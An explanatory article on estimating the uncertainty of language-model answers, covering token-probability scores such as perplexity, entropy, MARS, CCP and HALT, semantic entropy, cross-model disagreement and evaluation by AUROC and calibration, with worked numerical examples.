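# Token-level and logit-based uncertainty estimates for language models, and how to combine them with disagreement between models

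## What are token-level, logit-based and cross-model estimates of uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving each answer a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is true, and researchers call their plausible false statements hallucinations. If the numbers were reliable, a user could check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest. A bad number is worse than none. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong prediction gives false assurance, and the error may go unquestioned.

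As a language model writes, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next piece of text, or token, and converts these scores into probabilities. Token-level and logit-based estimates use these numbers to score the uncertainty of the answer. They need the least computation because the model has already produced the numbers. Cross-model estimates instead compare the answer with other models' answers to the same question.

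### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the network computes a logit, which is a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits does not change these probabilities. The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which is why some researchers look for information in the logits that the probabilities lack.

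The model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the toy probabilities flatten to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and at temperatures near 0, sampling becomes almost greedy. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

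The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A token-level score is any uncertainty score computed from these probabilities, or from the logits that the model converts into them. One common choice is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Another is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

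### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what the temperature will be tomorrow, which no amount of training data would settle. Questions with several right answers also have aleatoric uncertainty, since even a perfect model could give more than one answer.

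Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks, and more data or a better model would reduce it. For example, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. Its answer was 6, but the correct digit is 5.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on which models and inputs one allows. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), the main work on cross-model estimates, uses "aleatoric" for the variation among one model's answers to the same prompt, which is more clearly called self-consistency. Under the paper's usage, a model that answers the square-root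 question with 5, then 6, then 7 has high aleatoric uncertainty, even though the question has one right answer and the variation plainly comes from missing knowledge.

### One question and three sources of evidence

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When they asked directly, the model consistently gave the right answer, Scholastic, the book's American publisher. After they added a short paragraph before the question, in the voice of a student who wants help with a school project, the model answered "J.K. Rowling", the book's author.

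The model's token probabilities are the first place to look for a warning. Simhi and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer's first token, skipping filler such as "The answer is". It was 0.99, so a token-level score would not have flagged the answer as uncertain.

The next option is self-consistency, the degree to which repeated samples from one model agree in meaning. The idea is that a model without the answer will make up something different each time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested this early on by drawing 200 answers per question and computing their entropy. On a set of programming problems, entropy became a less reliable signal of uncertainty as model size increased, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

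Part of the difficulty is that different words can carry the same meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and a plain entropy counts them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples before they compute anything. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. If group $k$ holds $|C_k|$ of the $K$ samples, the text-only version of semantic entropy is

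$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}$$

Suppose six of ten samples mean Scholastic, three mean Bloomsbury (the British publisher) and one means Rowling. The entropy is then about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For ten samples, entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 here. When token probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues estimate $p_k$ from the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. They found that the two versions perform about equally well.

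For the Rowling answer, Simhi and colleagues sampled ten times at temperature 1 and computed a semantic entropy of zero, apart from rounding error. The second check therefore gives no more warning than the first.

Cross-model estimates compare a model's answers with those of other models. In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Kimia Hamidieh told MIT EECS that ChatGPT repeating an answer does not make it correct, but a different answer from Claude or Gemini is a reason to doubt it. Her group calls the model being judged the reference model and the others auxiliary models. Their estimate is roughly how much more the reference model's answers differ in meaning from the auxiliary models' answers than from one another. If the auxiliary models answer "Scholastic" to the publisher question, cross-model disagreement is high, which casts doubt on the Rowling answer.

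Simhi and colleagues did not run that comparison, and it could fail in two ways. The auxiliary models might make the same error, and then all three sources of evidence would indicate that the answer is safe. Or the reference model might output "Scholastic" while the others output "Bloomsbury", which would flag a correct answer.

### Confident errors

The Rowling answer is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats when sampled again. To count such cases, Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly when asked directly, changed the surrounding prompt, and collected the new mistakes. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the mistakes were still on the confident side. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025),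 reports a similar range of 9% to 43%.

The researchers chose prompts because they brought out mistakes, so these rates do not measure how often a model is confidently wrong in ordinary use. The rates also leave out questions to which the model never had the answer, where it can be just as confident. First-token probability is also a crude measure. In another published example, a Llama model names hydrogen gas, with a first-token probability of 0.98, when the right answer is hydrogen chloride. Both answers begin with "hydrogen", so most of that 0.98 may be unrelated to the choice between them. The semantic entropy, again zero up to rounding, is much better evidence of a confident error in that case.

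Confident errors seem to be a robust phenomenon. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's mistakes had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's mistakes had one of 0.9 or more. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did no better than the 9-billion-parameter version. The same confident errors recurred under two quite different prompts far more often than expected by chance, so random noise is an unlikely explanation.

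Drawing more samples also doesn't help much. Hamidieh and colleagues raised the number of samples from 5 to 20 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the self-consistency score of five models became only slightly better at detecting errors. This is expected, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer will produce it on the twentieth sample too. Farquhar and colleagues themselves state that semantic entropy does not address systematically wrong answers. To catch such errors, *SAC3* (2023), an earlier detection method, adds rephrased questions and a second model to the self-consistency check.

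In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared models on questions whose correct answers they had all learned, and found that the models went wrong on different ones. A second model may therefore be right where the first makes a confident slip like the Rowling one. It is much less likely to help with a popular misconception that every model has picked up from similar training text.

### How to tell a good score from a bad one

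Researchers usually evaluate uncertainty estimates by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of model and task.

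A risk-coverage curve is closer to how people would use a score. The system declines to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty, and the curve plots the error rate on the rest (the risk) against the share of questions it still answers (the coverage). The five models that Hamidieh and colleagues tested answered about 58% of the TriviaQA questions correctly on average. With self-consistency as the score, accuracy rose to 64% when the models answered 90% of the questions and to 69% when they answered 80%.

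Calibration is a different property from ranking. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can rank answers well without being calibrated. A score that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 has a perfect AUROC, but it is far too confident in the wrong answers. Conversely, a system that gets 58% of TriviaQA questions right and reports 58% confidence for every answer is calibrated on average, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors. Hamidieh and colleagues use the term "ranking calibration" when they report AUROC, but they are testing ranking.

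AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, and Simhi and colleagues object that this hides errors made with high certainty. Simple arithmetic supports their objection. If an uncertainty score ranks 90% of the wrong answers above every right one, and the other 10% below every right one, its AUROC is a high 0.90, even though that 10% contains the errors a user would trust most.

### What the user can see

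Which estimates anyone can compute depends on access to the model.

| Access | What the user receives | Estimates it allows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, internal states and all logits | All of them |
| Log-probability only | Text, with log-probabilities for the chosen tokens and a few alternatives | Scores from token probabilities, plus everything that needs only text |
| Text-only | Text | Self-consistency, text-only semantic entropy, cross-model disagreement |

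The middle level provides only part of the token distribution. LangChain, a software library for calling language models, documents a setting that returns between 1 and 20 candidate tokens per step, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, so token entropy computed from them is approximate. The logits cannot be recovered, because log-probabilities determine them only up to an additive constant.

Some providers have withdrawn even this much. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows developers how to print each token's log-probability beside its alternatives. But J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning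 models", which write out their working before they answer. Another thread there, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, the first such model. These are users' reports, not company policy statements, but they agree with one another.

Cross-model disagreement needs only text, which is a large part of its appeal. Adding a token-level score gives up some of that advantage, so it is worthwhile only if the score identifies errors or correct answers that the text comparison misjudges. Whether it does is an open question. Hamidieh and colleagues add cross-model disagreement to self-consistency, and leave for future work how best to combine it with other estimates, such as token-level and logit-based methods. Their experiments use perplexity and mean token entropy only as baselines, each tested alone against the sum.

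## How do token probabilities become a score for a whole answer?

The evidence on the Rowling answer included only one token probability, for its first token. Most answers have several tokens that matter, so a token-level score has to reduce their probabilities to one number. How it does this affects which errors it can detect.

### The basic scores on one example

Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gave to the $j$-th token of an answer with $L$ tokens. The most direct score is the sequence log-probability, which is the logarithm of the answer's joint probability:

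$$\log P = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j$$

With a minus sign in front, it becomes an uncertainty score. Dividing the sum by $L$ gives the length-normalised log-probability. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j\right)$$

Perplexity and length-normalised log-probability put answers in the same order of uncertainty, so their AUROC is always the same.

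Token entropy uses the whole distribution at a position, not just the token that the model chose. If $p_j(v)$ is the probability of candidate $v$ at position $j$, the entropy there is

$$H_j = -\sum_v p_j(v) \log p_j(v)$$

and the score for the answer is the mean or the maximum of these values. The minimum token probability keeps only the least likely token in the answer. The margin is the gap between the two likeliest candidates at a position, and the smallest margin can serve as the score for the answer.

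Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.98. At the third position, three alternatives had probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. At each of the other positions, a single alternative had all the remaining probability. Now suppose the model had added four filler tokens to the same answer, such as "The answer is", each with a probability of 0.99.

| Score | Four tokens | With four filler tokens |
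|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Negative sequence log-probability | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Negative length-normalised log-probability | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Maximum token entropy (nats) | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smallest margin | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both columns contain the same doubtful token, so if it is a wrong name or date, both answers are equally wrong. Yet the filler roughly halves the average negative log-probability. This dilution affects every score that averages over tokens.

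The joint probability barely changes in this example, but it has the opposite fault. Forty-five tokens with a probability of 0.97 each also have a joint probability of about 0.25, although none of them is doubtful. This length bias arises because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that the joint probability penalises a long answer relative to a short one with the same meaning.

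The minimum token probability, the maximum entropy and the smallest margin each depend on one position, so confident tokens elsewhere in the answer don't dilute them. But they also ignore any other uncertain tokens, so an answer with five uncertain tokens can get the same score as an answer with one. A compromise is to average over the few most uncertain tokens, as Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, although their token scores come from a second model's logits.

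Entropy and token probability can also disagree at a single position. If the model puts 98% on one token and 2% on another, the entropy is only 0.10 nats. But if sampling draws the 2% token, its negative log-probability is 3.9, which indicates high uncertainty despite the low entropy. Entropy can also vary when the token probability is fixed. A token with a probability of 0.30 may have one alternative at 0.70, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats, or seven at 0.10 each, which gives 1.97. The margin depends only on the top two candidates. It is also close to zero when those candidates are synonyms with similar probabilities, even though the choice between them doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

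### Does dividing by length help?

On short factual answers, the plain sum of log-probabilities has usually done better than the length-normalised score, although length normalisation is the standard remedy for length bias. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning*, compared four ways of combining token probabilities on SciQ, a set of science questions. They scored only the sentence that contained the decision, usually the first, to limit length bias. With a fine-tuned LLaMA model, the AUROC was 0.702 for the sum, 0.681 for the minimum token probability and 0.679 for the length-normalised score. With a fine-tuned Vicuna model, the corresponding figures were 0.705, 0.700 and 0.688.

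The gap is wider in *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026). Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the negative log-probability of the most likely answer scored 0.715 on average, and its length-normalised version scored 0.646. However, normalisation helped on all three datasets for one of the five models, Gemma-7B.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers label answers as right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeds 0.3. A correct answer wrapped in a long sentence overlaps less with a short reference, so a strict threshold will mark some long correct answers as wrong. A score that penalises length then looks more accurate than it is, because it gives these answers low confidence. Their threshold test fits this explanation. For Gemma-7B on SciQ, the length-normalised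 score led 0.751 to 0.726 at a lenient threshold of 0.1, but trailed 0.818 to 0.823 at a threshold of 0.5. Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check the answers, so word overlap cannot explain their result.

Token entropies can also be averaged or reduced to an extreme value. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) scored individual claims within longer texts. In preliminary experiments, the maximum token entropy in a claim detected errors noticeably better than the average or the minimum, as one would expect if averaging dilutes the signal from a few uncertain tokens.

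### Weighting the tokens that matter

A score can give more weight to the tokens that answer the question, instead of treating all tokens alike or keeping only one. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, which answers "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, but "of" accounts for a very large share of the measured uncertainty.

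Their method, SAR, has a token-level part that works in three steps. It first deletes each token in turn and uses a sentence-similarity model to compare the question and answer before and after the deletion. The relevance of the token is 1 minus the similarity, so deleting "density" gives a high value and deleting "an" a low one. It then divides each relevance by the total, so that the weights $\tilde{R}_j$ add up to 1. Finally, it takes the weighted sum

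$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \tilde{R}_j \log p_j$$

Duan and colleagues found that most tokens in answers from OPT-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, had low relevance, and that those tokens together contributed most of the uncertainty. Token-level SAR, which weights tokens by relevance, had an average AUROC of 0.678 across four instruction-tuned models and two datasets, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.675 for the plain sum. The weighting therefore makes up for the loss from length normalisation but adds almost nothing to the plain sum. The full method reaches 0.724, but that gain comes from comparing several sampled answers.

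Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, use a different test of importance and keep half of the length normalisation. Their score is

$$\bar{P} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j^{\,w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_j}{2}$$

where $u_j$ is the importance of token $j$. To find it, they split the answer into phrases, so that "William" and "Shakespeare" stay together. They remove one phrase at a time and pass the question, the full answer and the shortened answer to a small model that other researchers had trained to judge whether an answer matches a reference. The full answer takes the place of the reference, so the method needs no correct answer. If the judge's output falls from near 1 to near 0, the missing phrase was essential. A softmax then turns the drops into weights that add up to 1, and each phrase shares its weight equally among its tokens.

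The softmax uses a temperature of 0.01, which makes it close to winner-takes-all. If removing one phrase lowers the judge's output by 0.05 more than removing another, the first phrase gets about 150 times the weight. If the doubtful token in the earlier example receives all the importance, adding the filler raises the MARS score from 0.46 to 0.50, while the length-normalised probability rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Weighting therefore removes most of the dilution, provided the judge identifies the right phrase.

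Running the judge once per phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their weights in a single pass. On three question-answering datasets and five models, MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalised score by 0.028 on average. The gain was large on TriviaQA, where the AUROC for Mistral-7B rose from 0.726 to 0.780, and mostly between 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often ran to several sentences, the gain was only 0.005. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, uses MARS in place of length-normalised likelihood.

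In an ablation of MARS, Bakman and colleagues gave a phrase's whole weight to its most certain token, and the AUROC for Llama2-7B on TriviaQA fell from 0.751 to 0.699, slightly below the score without MARS. Splitting words into tokens explains the drop. Once a model has written "Shake", the next token "speare" is nearly certain and carries little information. Giving the whole weight to the least certain token did not lower the AUROC.

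Fadeeva and colleagues change the probabilities themselves. They observe that a model can split its probability at a given position between different facts it could state next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study; between words for the same fact, such as "art" and "painting"; or between incompatible facts, such as painting, acting and sculpture. Only the last kind of split suggests an error, so their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) removes the effect of the other two.

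For each word of a claim, the method takes the ten likeliest alternatives and substitutes them one by one. A small language-inference model then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the alternative counts as the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a rival fact of the same type. If the relation is neutral, the alternative belongs to some other kind of claim, and the method drops it. The score for the word is

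$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives that entail the original}}{\text{probability of alternatives that entail or contradict it}}$$

where the original word itself counts among those that entail. Suppose "painting" has a probability of 0.30 and "art" 0.25, while "sculpture" and "acting" have 0.10 and 0.05 and contradict it. A further 0.20 goes to words that would start a different claim. The raw probability of 0.30 looks doubtful, but CCP is 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79, because most of the spread concerned wording and the choice of topic. Function words such as "of" automatically get a value of 1. The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product over its words.

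Fadeeva and colleagues had language models write biographies of famous people and checked each claim automatically against Wikipedia. CCP had the highest AUROC for all four models they tested in English. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the joint probability and 0.58 for perplexity. On 100 claims by Vicuna 13b that people had labelled, CCP scored 0.78 and the Wikipedia-based checker scored 0.72, though 100 claims is a small sample. The language-inference step added between 3% and 8% to the running time, not counting the time GPT-4 took to split the text into claims.

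None of these weightings can detect a wrong answer that the model is confident in. The weights in SAR and MARS add up to 1, so the weighted average of the negative log-probabilities can never exceed the largest of them. If every token of a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, the answer gets a low uncertainty score whatever the weights. CCP has the same problem, because rival facts with almost no probability hardly affect the ratio.

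### Scoring only the likeliest answer

Another line of work keeps the plain sum but applies it only to the most likely answer. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that the negative log-probability of this answer is the right measure of uncertainty. It is a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers, because the entropy is the average of $-\log p$ and no answer has a smaller $-\log p$ than the most likely one. If even the most likely answer has a low probability, the model must be spreading its probability over many others.

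Finding the likeliest answer exactly would require searching all possible texts, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call its score G-NLL. The greedy answer may not be the likeliest one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and returns an answer with a joint probability of 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has a joint probability of 0.36. In their experiments, G-NLL still outperformed methods that sample many answers and group them by meaning. They warn that scoring a sampled answer, or dividing by length, can make the approximation worse.

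G-NLL does not account for meaning. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.3, the score reflects only the 0.5, although the model has given the right city a total of 0.8. How much this matters seems to vary between experiments. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the most likely answer's negative log-probability beat semantic entropy by 0.715 to 0.618. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy beat a single answer's score for every model and dataset, by 0.811 to 0.702 for Llama2-7B on TriviaQA. But they normalised the single answer's score by length, which Aichberger and colleagues advise against and which may have put that score at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage by computing it from beam-search answers, which are selected for high probability, instead of ordinary random samples.

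Nguyen and colleagues accept the argument for high-probability answers but think that one is too few. Their method, PRO, first appeared in November 2025 and also uses nothing but probabilities. It generates ten answers and keeps the $K$ likeliest, with probabilities $p_1 \geq \dots \geq p_K$. Every answer outside this set has a probability of at most $p_K$, so it contributes at least $-\log p_K$ per unit of probability to the entropy. If $r$ is the total probability of all the answers outside the set, this gives a lower bound on the entropy:

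$$\text{PRO} = r \log \frac{1}{p_K} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad r = 1 - (p_1 + \dots + p_K)$$

With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to the negative log-probability of the most likely answer. $K$ varies by question because the method keeps only answers whose probability exceeds a threshold.

PRO averaged 0.739 in the same 15 tests, compared with 0.715 for the most likely answer alone. About two thirds of that gain comes from one model, Llama2-13B, on two of the three datasets. With the two Falcon models, PRO and the single answer perform almost equally well. PRO's threshold also needs tuning on about 100 labelled questions for each model and dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. This tuning, and the need for ten answers instead of one, make PRO less simple than its name suggests.

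The published calculation also has a problem with repeated answers. One of the paper's examples asks for the sixth president of the United States. The ten generated answers include "John Quincy Adams" three times, each with a probability of 0.455, so the listed probabilities add up to well over 1. PRO comes out at 0.40, below the single-answer value of 0.79, but a valid bound cannot fall as $K$ grows. Counting each distinct answer once gives 1.36. If the experiments treat repeats the same way, PRO partly measures how often the same answer recurs, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from a better estimate of entropy.

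### When the API returns only a few candidates

The sequence log-probability, perplexity and minimum token probability need only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the other candidates, and an API gives its user at most the top 20 or so. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built for this situation.

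They compute the entropy at each position from the top $K$ candidates and leave out the rest. The entropy production rate, or EPR, is the average over the answer:

$$\text{EPR}_K = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{j,k} \log_2 p_{j,k}$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th likeliest token at position $j$, and the result is in bits. To see how much the truncation costs, let $Q$ be the probability that the top $K$ candidates leave over. The missing entropy is greatest when the remaining tokens share $Q$ equally. In their set-up the model could sample only from the top 50 tokens, so the missing part is at most

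$$Q\left[\log_2(50-K) - \log_2 Q\right]$$

In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, the median $Q$ was below 0.0001 for $K = 10$. By the formula, truncation then omits at most 0.002 bits, which is negligible. But the median token is easy to predict. Where the model is undecided and $Q$ is 0.1, as much as 0.86 bits could be missing, so truncation causes the largest errors at the positions that matter most.

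The score also depends on how the missing probability is handled. EPR uses the returned probabilities as they are. If a model gave all 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability, the top 15 would contribute about 0.002 bits, and the score would suggest near-certainty. Rescaling the 15 probabilities to add up to 1 would instead give 3.9 bits, the maximum for 15 candidates. Real distributions are rarely that flat, but the example shows that the two versions of truncated entropy can move in opposite directions.

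EPR needs no training, but Moslonka and colleagues also trained a weighted version, WEPR. For each rank from 1 to 15, WEPR computes the average and the maximum of the entropy contribution $-p \log_2 p$ over the answer. The maximum is meant to catch a single doubtful token that the average would dilute. A logistic regression on TriviaQA answers labelled right or wrong learns a weight for each of these 30 numbers, plus a constant.

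| AUROC, range over four models | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 0.75–0.81 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.73–0.91 |
| WEPR | 0.82–0.86 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.82–0.94 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten extra samples | 0.70–0.81 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.64–0.80 |

WEPR beat SelfCheckGPT, a self-consistency method that compares an answer with further samples, for every model on every task. Its calculation takes under a tenth of a millisecond once the answer exists. Its lead over EPR is smaller on WebQuestions, which it was not trained on. For the missing-context column, the models answered 50 questions about a company's annual report, with and without the relevant page, and the detector had to identify the answers written without it. Good results there show that entropy rises when the model lacks a source, which is useful for document search, but they don't show that the detector can spot wrong answers.

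The four models had 8 to 24 billion parameters and gave short answers. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms where a model was only choosing between phrasings, especially at the start of an answer.

About ten candidates seem to be enough. For several of the models tested, the AUROC of WEPR stopped rising once $K$, the number of candidates, reached about 8 to 10. Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP did no better with more than 8 candidates, and 0.02 worse with 5. They suggest that CCP did less well on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's API returned only five candidates at the time.

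### Long answers and reasoning traces

The simple scores all work poorly on long text. Suppose an answer has 2,000 tokens, one with a probability of 0.30 and the others with 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.0107, compared with 1.0101 if every token had a probability of 0.99, and the joint probability is around one in a billion in both cases. The minimum token probability picks out the 0.30 only because the example is artificial. In real text of that length, word choice alone produces many unlikely tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong.

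Fadeeva and colleagues found some evidence of this decline at moderate lengths. In the biographies, the scores became less accurate as they included later sentences. The researchers suggest that the models stated well-known facts first and harder ones afterwards, so length may not be the only cause.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, try to avoid the problem by treating the log-probabilities as a time series instead of averaging them. At each token, their detector receives the top 20 log-probabilities and five numbers computed from them, including the entropy of the candidates and the rank of the chosen token. Another of the five is close to a margin. It is the change, since the previous token, in the entropy of the choice between the chosen token and its most probable alternative. A recurrent neural network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. The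 detector then averages the network's output over the 15% of positions with the strongest response, so that a short burst of uncertainty is not lost among thousands of easy tokens.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled responses to general tasks and tested it on ten kinds of task, including five reasoning tasks that the training data did not cover. In one reasoning problem, the model has to count the pieces of fruit in a list, but it includes a carrot and adds up the numbers wrongly. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the detector's F1 scores on faithful and hallucinated responses. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores only 0.33. With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.67 overall and perplexity scored 0.34.

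The order of the tokens accounts for much of the difference. Simple classifiers given only summary statistics of the same features scored at most 0.43, while every network that processed the sequence scored above 0.55. Length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so it is not the main explanation.

HALT's results on reasoning tasks are less stable than its overall score. On mathematical problems, HALT scored 0.73 and perplexity 0.44, but the margin-like feature alone, averaged over the response, scored 0.67. On algorithmic problems, HALT scored 0.77 with log-probabilities from Llama but only 0.33 with those from Qwen 2.5 7B. On code, it did worse than simply averaging the entropy among the rejected candidates. Each model also needs its own detector, because a detector trained on one model's log-probabilities transfers poorly to another's. The Llama version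 fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when tested on Qwen's, where random guessing would score 0.51.

Another limitation is that Shapiro and colleagues did not test Llama or Qwen on its own reasoning. They took responses from existing datasets and ran the finished text through the model to get the probability it gave each token. A low value means that Llama would not have written that step, which differs from being uncertain about a step it did write. They did test HALT on Llama's own answers, but on reading comprehension and summaries, not on reasoning. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 on news summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

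Moslonka and colleagues excluded extended reasoning from their study. Outside researchers could not run such a test on OpenAI's reasoning models, because these reportedly do not return log-probabilities.

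## Do token probabilities measure aleatoric uncertainty?

Token-level scores describe how a language model spreads its probability over the texts it could write. Researchers often call that spread aleatoric uncertainty, which means uncertainty that comes from the question itself and that more training would not remove. The label is correct only if the model's probabilities match the true distribution of answers, and the probabilities alone cannot show whether they do.

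The label comes from earlier work on classifiers. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) counts the whole entropy of a single probabilistic predictor as aleatoric and sets its epistemic uncertainty to 0, because such a predictor "pretends to have precise knowledge" of the distribution. A single set of probabilities cannot express doubt about those probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on very little data, so the percentage alone does not show how certain she is of it.

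### The same prediction can be right or wrong

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers to a question and $p$ the model's distribution, both over meanings instead of exact wordings. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two. This is the average of $-\log p$ over answers drawn from the true distribution, and it splits exactly into two parts:

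$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, $p^*$. The epistemic part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's distribution, $p$, matches $p^*$ and positive otherwise. Calling it epistemic assumes that a better model could match $p^*$. The entropy of $p$ does not appear in the equation.

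Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. The table shows three possible truths.

| True distribution | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally right (50/50) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One answer right more often (80/20) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Only one answer right (100/0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

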